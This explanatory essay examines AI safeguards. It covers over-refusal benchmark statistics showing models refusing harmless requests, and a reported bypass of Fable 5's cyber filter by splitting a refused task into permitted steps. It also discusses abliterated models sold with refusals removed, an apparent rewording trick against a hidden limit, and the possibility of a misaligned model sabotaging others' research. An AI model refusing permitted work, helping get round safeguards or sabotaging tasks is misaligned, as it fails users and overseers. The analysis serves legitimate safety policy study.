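When a model declines a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. They measure it with benchmarks of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, and the result depends heavily on which requests they choose.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six recent models on several benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, an older set of harmless questions containing alarming words, the models refused between 0.4% and 2.8%. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. Across the 5,914 harmless prompts in the combined pool, Opus 5 refused 354, or 6%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1,403, or 24%. On Anthropic's own harmless requests, Opus 5 had refused only 0.09%. The benchmarks overstate how often ordinary users meet refusals, because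 they use prompts that tend to provoke them, but they show more clearly which subjects lead to refusals.

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.836 between the two, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, for instance, scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless questions.

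The correlation describes current models and doesn't prove that the tradeoff is unavoidable. Biology has the most detailed evidence on this, from a benchmark called BioTIER. To build it, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 specialists write 542 prompts in three groups:

- 249 concern the most dangerous subjects, such as getting around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The researchers think that models should refuse these for all general users.
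- 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. The researchers would allow these for verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless, including some that deliberately come close to the dangerous subjects. Models should always answer these.

They gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. The table shows some of the results, with the first two groups combined.

| Model | Refused dangerous or dual-use prompts | Answered harmless prompts |
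|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20, first test | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first test | 45.5% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | 73.5% | Within about 2 points of the first test |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic models, whose mistaken refusals were concentrated among the prompts closest to dangerous subjects. Sonnet 4.6 would rarely refuse a teacher asking about photosynthesis, but it might refuse one preparing a lesson on the history of bioweapons.

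Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence that stricter safeguards don't have to burden harmless users. Between the two tests, its refusals of restricted prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in the earlier test. But Gemini still answered about a quarter of the restricted prompts, and the last few are probably the hardest to block without also blocking similar harmless ones. Many of the new refusals would also burden a verified virologist, because more than a third of the restricted prompts concern dual-use work.

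Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set describes the same protein-design task for a harmless target, a borderline one and a dual-use one. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. Since only the target changes, a difference in refusals must come from how risky the target seems.

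Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%. The researchers measured how well each model distinguished dual-use targets from harmless ones by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless targets from its rate on dual-use ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, with 0.787 out of a possible 1, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and refused dual-use targets no more often, so the drop came mostly from refusing more harmless work.

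This score treats every refusal of a dual-use target as correct, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin could become an antidote, and the prompts describe legitimate research. The researchers used a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts to check for real failures. All four Claude models refused every one, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1%.

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, also had very different results on the two biology benchmarks. It refused nearly 95% of Weidener and colleagues' prompts but fewer than 30% of the restricted prompts in BioTIER. The teams used different prompts and instructions, so a single over-refusal rate is not very informative about a model without the prompts used to measure it.

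### What removal costs

When a developer removes a skill from every version of a model, defenders lose it along with attackers.

Security teams often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to repair first. Opus 5, which Anthropic did not train on cyber tasks, is much weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, although its smaller size may be part of the reason. Anthropic can switch off Opus 5's filter for a security team, but the model will still lack Mythos 5's skill.

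Removing one subject can also harm a model's performance in related ones. When Glarou and Jaggi removed medicine from small models, every method they tried also made the models worse at biology. A medical student using such a model would get worse help with biology, which nobody meant to restrict, and no access programme could restore what was lost.

In one respect, though, a clean removal is easier on ordinary users than a filter. A filter may block a question about a computer virus or a school biology lesson because it resembles something dangerous, but a model that has lost only the dangerous knowledge doesn't need to refuse it. Removal therefore suits knowledge that almost nobody needs for good purposes, while skills that many people need for such purposes are better kept in the model and filtered.

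Marshall and colleagues would leave only the most dangerous biology subjects out of the training data, which they describe as a minute proportion of biomedical knowledge, and limit access to dual-use research to verified scientists. Even the most dangerous subjects have some legitimate users. A company that screens DNA orders needs to know how people might evade its checks. The researchers would also let specially vetted biosecurity experts ask about these subjects to test what a restricted model can still do. If a developer removed the knowledge from every version, those experts would have to rely on other sources.

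### Do capability limits cause most of the loss?

Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability limits cause most of the performance lost in safety training. If they are right, developers could recover much of that loss by making the limits more precise, without weakening a model's values.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, and Anthropic says the two perform effectively the same in sessions without a fallback. Without its classifiers, Fable 5 refused almost none of Anthropic's harmless requests. Its score on GPQA Diamond collapsed when Vals AI counted blocks as failures. The drop therefore came from a limit on capability rather than the model's own judgement.

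But the conjecture is about safety training, and Fable 5's classifiers are separate software that doesn't change the model's training. Both versions also had the same training in values, so comparing them couldn't reveal whether that training made them worse at some tasks.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *SSP-Bench*, models wrongly refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Refusing to discuss a painful historical event looks more like a clumsy attempt to be respectful than an effort to withhold a dangerous skill, and most people would count being respectful as a matter of values.

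To test the conjecture, a developer could train four versions of one base model: one with no safety training, one taught only good values, one given only capability limits, and one given both. Comparing them on difficult harmless tasks would show how much each kind of training reduces performance, and whether the two reduce it more together than separately. The developer would have to decide in advance whether to count refusing to help with a pathogen as a value or a capability limit, since a model taught only good values would refuse even without capability limits. Until someone runs such an experiment, the conjecture is plausible for subjects like biology and cybersecurity, where the filters are broad, but doubtful for refusals in everyday conversation.

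## Whether restrictions prevent harm when similar tools exist

A filter that mistakenly blocks legitimate requests is justified only if it also stops some attacks. Refusing to help an attacker may not prevent the attack, because the attacker could get similar help from another model or an ordinary hacking tool. The benefit of a restriction depends on how much better the restricted model is than whatever the attacker would use instead.

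### The advantage over the next best tool

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

harm prevented = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate with the next best tool) × share of attempts blocked

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, and 30% of them would succeed with the model's help. The company blocks 90 of the 100 from getting that help, and all 90 switch to the next best tool.

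| | Next best tool gives 25% success | Next best tool gives 5% success |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with no restriction | 30 | 30 |
| Successes among the 10 people who get past the filter | 3 | 3 |
| Successes among the 90 people who switch | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Total successes with the restriction | 25.5 | 7.5 |
| Successes prevented | 4.5 | 22.5 |

A filter prevents less harm when blocked users can switch to a tool that is nearly as good. Suppose 30 of 100 attempted attacks would succeed with an unfiltered model, and anyone the filter blocks uses the next best tool instead. A filter that blocks 90% of attempts prevents 22.5 successful attacks if that tool has a 5% success rate, but only a fifth as many, 4.5, if it has a 25% success rate. Blocking 99% instead prevents another 2.25 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

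The estimate is too low if some people give up when the company blocks them, and too high if the restriction also takes the model away from defenders. If losing the model slowed defenders' repairs enough to raise attackers' success with the alternative from 25% to 30%, the restriction would prevent no harm.

Companies can also draw the wrong conclusion from the formula if each applies it alone. Suppose two companies' models each give attackers a 30% chance of success, and the next best tool gives 5%. If only one company restricts its model, attackers use the other, so each company could conclude that its own filter is pointless. But if both block the same 90% of attempts, they prevent 22.5 successes per 100 attempts. Safeguards already differ between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in tests by the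 research organisation FAR.AI, which broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

### The Fable 5 bypass

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much Fable 5 added to what attackers already had. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, tested it that week. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper after Anthropic shared it with her, describes the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model produced code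 showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

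The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening it imposed export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

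On 26 June, the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included telling the government about malicious activity.

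While the models were offline, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. If these results are right, Fable 5 had no advantage on the reported tasks, and blocking those tasks would prevent no harm, even with a perfect filter.

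Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, and it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. By its own account, the company was making programmers' work harder to block help that attackers could get from weaker models. The new classifier probably did more to restore Anthropic's permission to sell the model than to protect anyone from an attack.

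### Where other accounts differ

Government officials thought the bypass was much more serious. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

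One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's level of capability. Anthropic's own tests give some support to the claim that Mythos had an advantage, since Mythos 5 wrote complete exploits for unknown flaws and Opus 4.8 wrote none. A bypass that unlocked this skill would have given attackers help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

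Anthropic says the reported technique unlocked nothing of the kind. But Amazon's test was a poor way to check, because it used flaws that were already public or planted, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes those it reviewed as relatively simple. Strong and weak models can get the same results on simple flaws. The matching results therefore show that these answers gave attackers nothing new, but not that the technique would have failed on harder flaws.

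The government may have had another reason to act. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that it acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the bypass. If the suspicion was correct, a stricter filter on Fable 5 would not have helped, because the group already had the less restricted model.

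Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. According to Kahn (2026), Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She argued that developers can't remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. CyberScoop reports that dozens of experts signed an open letter against the controls. Their view deserves weight, but most of them had not seen Amazon's paper.

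Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both versions of its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement concerns how hard the safeguards are to bypass, while the dispute was about what an attacker gains by bypassing them. On 26 June, the think tank CNAS (2026) still considered the severity of the bypass contested.

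### Scoring a bypass by what it adds

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was. Anthropic's draft scale is meant to provide one for cybersecurity. The table shows what counts as a low or high score on each of its four parts:

| Part of the score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
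| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. For example, the assessor might raise it because a narrow technique had uncovered a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or because the developer had no way to fix the problem soon.

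Capability gain matters more than the other three parts of the scale because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at level 0. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's bypass is level 0, even though it was easy to use and soon became public. Those two traits would raise the level if the officials were right that the bypass unlocked abilities unique to Mythos. Both sides would still have needed better evidence about capability gain to settle the dispute, and applying the scale would have made that clear.

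Scoring a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do has a drawback, because those tools include other companies' models. Once one company's model provides a dangerous capability, a bypass that unlocks the same capability in any other model scores lower. That is reasonable for a company deciding which bypass to fix first. But a government that wants to protect the public should also ask what would happen if every company blocked the capability. Otherwise, it could treat a danger as minor because several companies had failed to control it.

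The baseline can also change quickly. In July, Anthropic itself released Opus 5, which finds unknown flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 does. A bypass that unlocked only that skill would have provided a smaller capability gain in August than in June.

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a similar rating system.

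### What no filter can guarantee

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at the June talks insisted on safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. There are theoretical reasons to think no company can meet that demand. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*, studied filters that judge a text by its meaning, as safety classifiers do.

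Their first argument is that no filter can correctly judge the harmfulness of every program a model might write. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Only some programs are harmful, so Rice's result applies to harmfulness.

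Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the researchers concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that judges almost all programs correctly, and antivirus software is useful despite facing the same difficulty.

The second argument also covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its answer into any reversible disguise the user requests, and that the filter has no information about which disguise the user can undo. The proof disguises each of several forbidden texts as a different permitted text. The filter can't distinguish these disguised texts from harmless ones. If it must exclude every possible hidden meaning, its only consistent options are to allow every text or none.

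This result is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because it assumes a text is forbidden if it could conceivably carry a harmful meaning, while a real filter can act on the likely meaning. It also doesn't cover detectors that read a model's internal activity, such as the probe in Anthropic's cyber classifier. Glukhov and colleagues excluded such detectors because they offer no clear guarantees.

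Even if a filter judged every answer correctly, someone could collect several harmless answers in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. Checking each conversation more carefully wouldn't prevent this, because each answer is harmless on its own. A company could look for patterns across a user's conversations, but it can't see what the same person asks a competitor's model.

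The person assembling the pieces still has to know which ones to ask for and how they fit together. Anyone who knows that much probably gains less from the model than a beginner would. This weakness is therefore a bigger problem for restrictions meant to slow skilled attackers than for those meant to stop amateurs.

These arguments rule out a perfect filter, which Anthropic also says it can't provide, but they don't establish what share of attempts a filter can block in practice. Glukhov and colleagues suggest borrowing access controls from computer security, which are closer to trusted access than to a better classifier.

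### Models sold without safeguards

An attacker doesn't have to get past Fable 5's filter if a good enough model is available without one. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, sells such a model. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration launched its latest version on 31 August, based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released earlier that month. Abliteration says it found and removed the mechanism that makes GLM-5.3 refuse requests, without changing the model's reasoning or coding ability. It advertises the result for "offensive cyber" work that other models refuse to do.

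A company spokesperson said its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Security professionals are a plausible market for the company, as some had complained that Fable 5 refused harmless requests. Strict filters on the best models may therefore send some legitimate customers to a supplier with almost no filters.

Anyone with the right skills could already have altered GLM-5.3, because its weights are public. Abliteration offers the altered model as a finished product, so people with less technical skill can use it. In the formula, this raises the success rate with the next best tool, even though GLM-5.3 is no more capable than before.

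Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Lawmakers could regulate a company in California, but that would not affect people who download the original weights and alter them privately. Wright notes that the federal government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release exempts all open-source models.

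How much these products weaken other companies' restrictions depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In June, Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "within months". In July, Nextgov reported that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of the major American companies' models. These are rough indications, because neither gave a measurement and Moussouris was arguing against the export controls at the time.

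The gap between closed and open models also varies widely by skill, so a single figure would be misleading. If Anthropic's results are right, there was no gap in finding the flaws in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7, whose earlier versions anyone can download, found them too. The gap may be much larger for long biological research projects, where Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more dangerous than its own next best model. Even if open models lag by a few months, restrictions can matter for longer than that, because closed models also improve and companies can move their restrictions to newer skills that open models still lack.

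Developers would best protect against altered open-weight models by leaving the most dangerous knowledge out of their models before release. American companies can't make that choice for Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues it was still unclear how the US government would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

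### What delay and higher costs are worth

Defenders of restrictions, including Anthropic and Siddiqui and colleagues, can accept all this and still argue that slowing attackers down is worthwhile.

The formula can be used to estimate the value of a delay. Suppose there are 100 attempts a month and a filter blocks 90% of them. Attempts that get the restricted model's help succeed 30% of the time. Blocked users turn to the next best tool, which gives a 5% success rate for six months, until a new open-weight model raises it to 25%. The restriction prevents 22.5 successes a month before the new model arrives and 4.5 a month afterwards, for a total of 162 over the year. If the new model arrives after only two months, the restriction still prevents 90.

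Delaying access to a capability prevents more harm if defenders use the time well. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to 12 American technology and financial companies and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. On computers whose owners install the updates, those flaws stay repaired after open models catch up. In biology, a few months could give DNA manufacturers time to improve their screening, though no defence there works as quickly as a software update.

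The argument for delay is much weaker when a restriction also stops defenders. The June controls cut off access to Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and the National Security Agency. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, said the controls restricted only organisations that needed to test their own systems. Moussouris made the same complaint in July about filters that "shoot down defenders" while adversaries carry on. Trusted access avoids much of this problem, but only for the defenders a company admits.

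An attacker has little reason to spend $10,000 getting past Fable 5's filter if a product without safeguards can do the same job for much less, so raising the cost of a bypass matters only for tasks that the cheaper product can't do. A bypass that costs $10,000 to discover may also be free to use once someone publishes it, which is why Anthropic's scale includes discoverability. A company that monitors for public bypasses can block them before many people use them.

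High costs deter some attackers much more than others. They may stop a bored teenager or a small criminal group, but a government can pay for months of specialist work or try to steal the weights. A government may also have its own experts and tools, so the model could give it less advantage over the alternatives.

A company has to test restricted tasks on current open-weight models to judge when a restriction has stopped being useful. Anthropic ran such a comparison after the government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5. If it had published one at launch, using flaws hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, officials and security experts would have had much better evidence about what the bypass put at risk.

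## Whether users must be told about a restriction

Outsiders can test what a restriction achieves only if they can tell when it is active. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction that weakened its help with developing leading language models and, by design, gave users no notice. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction.

### The hidden limit

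Anthropic disclosed the limit on page 13 of a 319-page system card. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The limit covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on pretraining pipelines, systems that spread training across many chips, and chip design.

For these requests, Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's own answer rather than hand the request to another model, as it does for biology and cybersecurity. It could alter the prompt before the model read it, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or apply a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a silent switch to a less capable model, but the original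 system card rules that out. Anthropic says that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to apparent distress, though the version it launched did not increase the signs of distress.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The first figure is a share of all traffic, so it is a poor measure of how much the affected users lost. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weaker answers. The true share was probably lower, because companies that train language models are likely to be heavy users. Outsiders could not check the estimate. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many people on Twitter were confident the real rate was much higher.

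Anthropic did not mention this limit in its launch announcement. It promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to another model, and said that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions where this did not happen. The limit secretly weakened answers without switching models, so a customer who had read only the announcement would have expected full performance.

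### Anthropic's reasons and its reversal

Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most willing to break those terms. A spokesperson later gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a further reason, that foreign adversaries might use Claude to optimise their chips and erode an American advantage.

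These reasons support limiting the help, but they don't explain why the limit should be hidden. Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Attackers can probe a visible limit by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, a classifier needs a wider safety margin, which catches more harmless work. A developer that shows no notice can target the limit more narrowly. Anthropic said this had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

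The concern about probing is reasonable. thezvi quotes a user who said Fable 5 would help with his research as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". He was probably joking, but a rival company could actually use software to generate rewordings until it found some that got past the restriction.

On 10 June, Anthropic reversed the policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize." Flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and customers who connect their own software to the model would receive a reason for each block. Anthropic warned that the change would flag more harmless requests until it improved the classifiers.

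According to Anthropic, frontier model development and biology were among the categories with the lowest false positive rates by September. That ranking is only relative to its other classifiers, and the company has not published the share of traffic that the visible limit affects. Still, it suggests that a visible classifier for this subject could be fairly precise. Secrecy probably gained Anthropic some time, but it doesn't seem to have been the only way to protect harmless work.

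### Faults that users can't see

Critics thought a tool should either do what its user asks or tell them that it won't. Someone who gets a refusal can try another model or ask a colleague, but someone who gets subtly poor code may blame their own data and spend weeks looking for a fault that isn't there. Suppose weakened code makes a $1 million training run 10% more expensive. An hour spent getting a second opinion could have saved $100,000, but the engineer had no reason to seek one. Users can't know how much to trust a model if its developer secretly changes how reliable it is from one request to the next.

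In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert calls a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without telling him. He thinks the next step could be a model that silently manipulates a workplace when it judges a use of AI unsafe, though he does not accuse Anthropic of this.

A hidden limit also affects people whose requests it never touches, because they can't be sure it didn't weaken their answers. thezvi argues that if people worry about 3% of their requests, the damage is much worse than that of a visible limit that fires on 0.3%. In a hypothetical example, a hidden limit weakens 300 out of a million answers, and users spend 2,500 hours rechecking 30,000 answers at five minutes each. A visible limit that catches 3,000 requests, ten times as many, wastes 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. With these times,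 the hidden limit wastes more time whenever users recheck more than 1.2% of their answers, even before counting the harm from the weakened answers.

Nobody has measured how many people rechecked their work in June. It is plausible that users were suspicious, though, because developers had complained earlier in the year that Anthropic had quietly made changes that worsened Claude Code.

### Measurements that outsiders can't rely on

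Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that keeping the restriction secret would stop academics from benchmarking the model. If some answers are deliberately weak and evaluators can't tell which, they can't separate the model's ability from the effect of the restriction in a benchmark score.

This is a particular problem for AI development because safety researchers want to know how much models can accelerate it. An academic group testing the public version of Fable 5 might have found it mediocre at building training systems and concluded that the danger was further off than it was. Anthropic could give selected evaluators an unrestricted version, but other researchers would have to trust those evaluators' results.

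Hidden weakening also makes it harder to recognise when the model misbehaves. In the same system card, Anthropic considers the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. If Fable 5 had given a competitor bad code, the competitor couldn't have told whether Anthropic had weakened the answer or the model had sabotaged the work against Anthropic's wishes. A visible fallback makes this confusion less likely.

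### Safety and commercial interest

Like the block on distillation, a limit on helping competitors protects Anthropic's business whether or not it protects the public. Lambert thought this limit looked much more like an attempt by Anthropic to protect its market position, partly because the company had chosen visible classifiers for other dangerous subjects. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

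Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopolistic behaviour. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect, quoted in Futurism, felt that Anthropic was telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research."

A commercial benefit doesn't prove that the safety reason is false. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points out that a sincere company and a power-seeking one might act the same way here, and argues that the more important question is who gets to decide. Disclosure would still give outsiders better evidence, because researchers could compare the requests a company blocks with its stated reasons. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Anthropic's filters were catching its work on GPU inference (running finished models on graphics chips). Blocking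 inference work is harder to justify as a way to stop others from training dangerous models, and a record of visible blocks would help show whether Anthropic was doing it.

Jeremy Howard, who had warned in 2023 that safety rules could concentrate power, thought Anthropic's policy restricted the wrong people. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no lab would gain a dangerous lead. Howard doesn't want to slow AI's self-improvement, but he argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should start by restricting its own staff. Anthropic's researchers were using the model to automate much of their frontier work.

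The proposal would narrow the gap between labs without necessarily slowing AI development. The second-best lab could use the leader's model to build a better one. That lab would then have to stop using its new model, but the former leader could use it to build the next. The rule would also give the strongest model to developers with weaker safeguards, and outsiders would struggle to verify that the leader was keeping its promise.

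Anthropic has a related reason for not stopping alone. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company said a slowdown would have to be coordinated worldwide so that the "least cautious" couldn't catch up. That is a good answer to Howard's particular rule but a weaker one to his complaint about fairness, because Anthropic was asking outsiders to accept a limit for safety while its own researchers kept the full benefit of the model. It could at least publish how much its researchers rely on the model for the work it restricts for outsiders.

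### One request under three designs

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to speed up software that trains a language model on 2,000 chips. The request would look the same whether the engineer worked for a university or for a company that Anthropic doesn't want to help. Anthropic could refuse openly, pass the request to a weaker model and tell the user, or secretly weaken the answer.

| | Open refusal | Declared fallback | Silent weakening |
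|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | Gets no help, but knows to look elsewhere | Gets some help and knows which model gave it | May build on a poor answer without knowing it is poor |
| Attacker | Learns that the wording triggered the limit and can try again | Learns the same, but may settle for the weaker answer | Has to test the answer to find out |
| Evaluator | Can count the refusals | Can count the fallbacks and analyse them separately | Can't separate the model's ability from the restriction |

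Switching to a weaker model and telling the user suits most honest users better than a refusal, but someone in the middle of a long project may not want a weaker model to work on it. Anthropic lets users of its apps turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

Silent weakening has an advantage only against attackers, and the advantage is smaller when they can easily test the answer. Training software is easy to test because an engineer can measure how fast it runs and compare it with code from another model. A well-funded lab would probably notice the problem sooner than a student, so secrecy may work best against the people Anthropic has least reason to fear. Anthropic has other ways to discourage probing. It charges for blocked requests in this category, as it does in biology, and it could search its stored traffic to find accounts that send many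 versions of the same request.

Anthropic's own results show why declaring a fallback helps evaluators. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a safeguard and finished on Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself. The fallbacks therefore probably explain much of the gap. If the safeguards had silently weakened Fable 5's answers instead, an outside evaluator would have seen only the lower score and might have concluded that Fable 5 was worse at programming.

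### What a developer can reasonably keep secret

Developers can't announce every restriction in every answer. thezvi points out that all AI companies inhibit some outputs in ways users can't see, such as by training models to avoid sexual or violent material, and that the companies often don't know what else this training has inhibited. Models also can't reliably report what data filtering kept them from learning. But a developer can publish what it trained the model to avoid or left out of the data. Outsiders can then test for the gap, which is much easier when the limit is a stable part of the model than when a hidden classifier applies it only to some requests.

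Developers can also justify keeping detection rules secret if they disclose the policy and tell users each time it applies. Anthropic now does this for frontier model development. Users see a notice when a request falls back to Opus 5, and the company's support page lists the restricted tasks, including some code for non-standard chips, but not the exact patterns that trigger the classifier. Attackers could use those patterns to avoid detection, and honest users don't need them to look for help elsewhere or report a mistake. Secret rules make it harder to check whether the company applies its policy fairly, but an independent auditor could examine them in confidence.

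The June policy shows why disclosing a policy isn't enough. Anthropic had described the hidden limit in the system card, but users still couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer. The company deserves some credit for publishing the policy, because criticising it only for what it disclosed could encourage others to disclose less.

The case for secretly weakening a model's answers is stronger when a company has good evidence that a user is planning an attack. A refusal might alert the attacker, while a useless answer could waste their time. But the company could suspend the account instead, and thezvi prefers bans or a list of approved users to hidden changes. If the company had the wrong person, a suspension would at least give them a reason to appeal, whereas a vaccine researcher given a deliberately faulty laboratory protocol might follow it.
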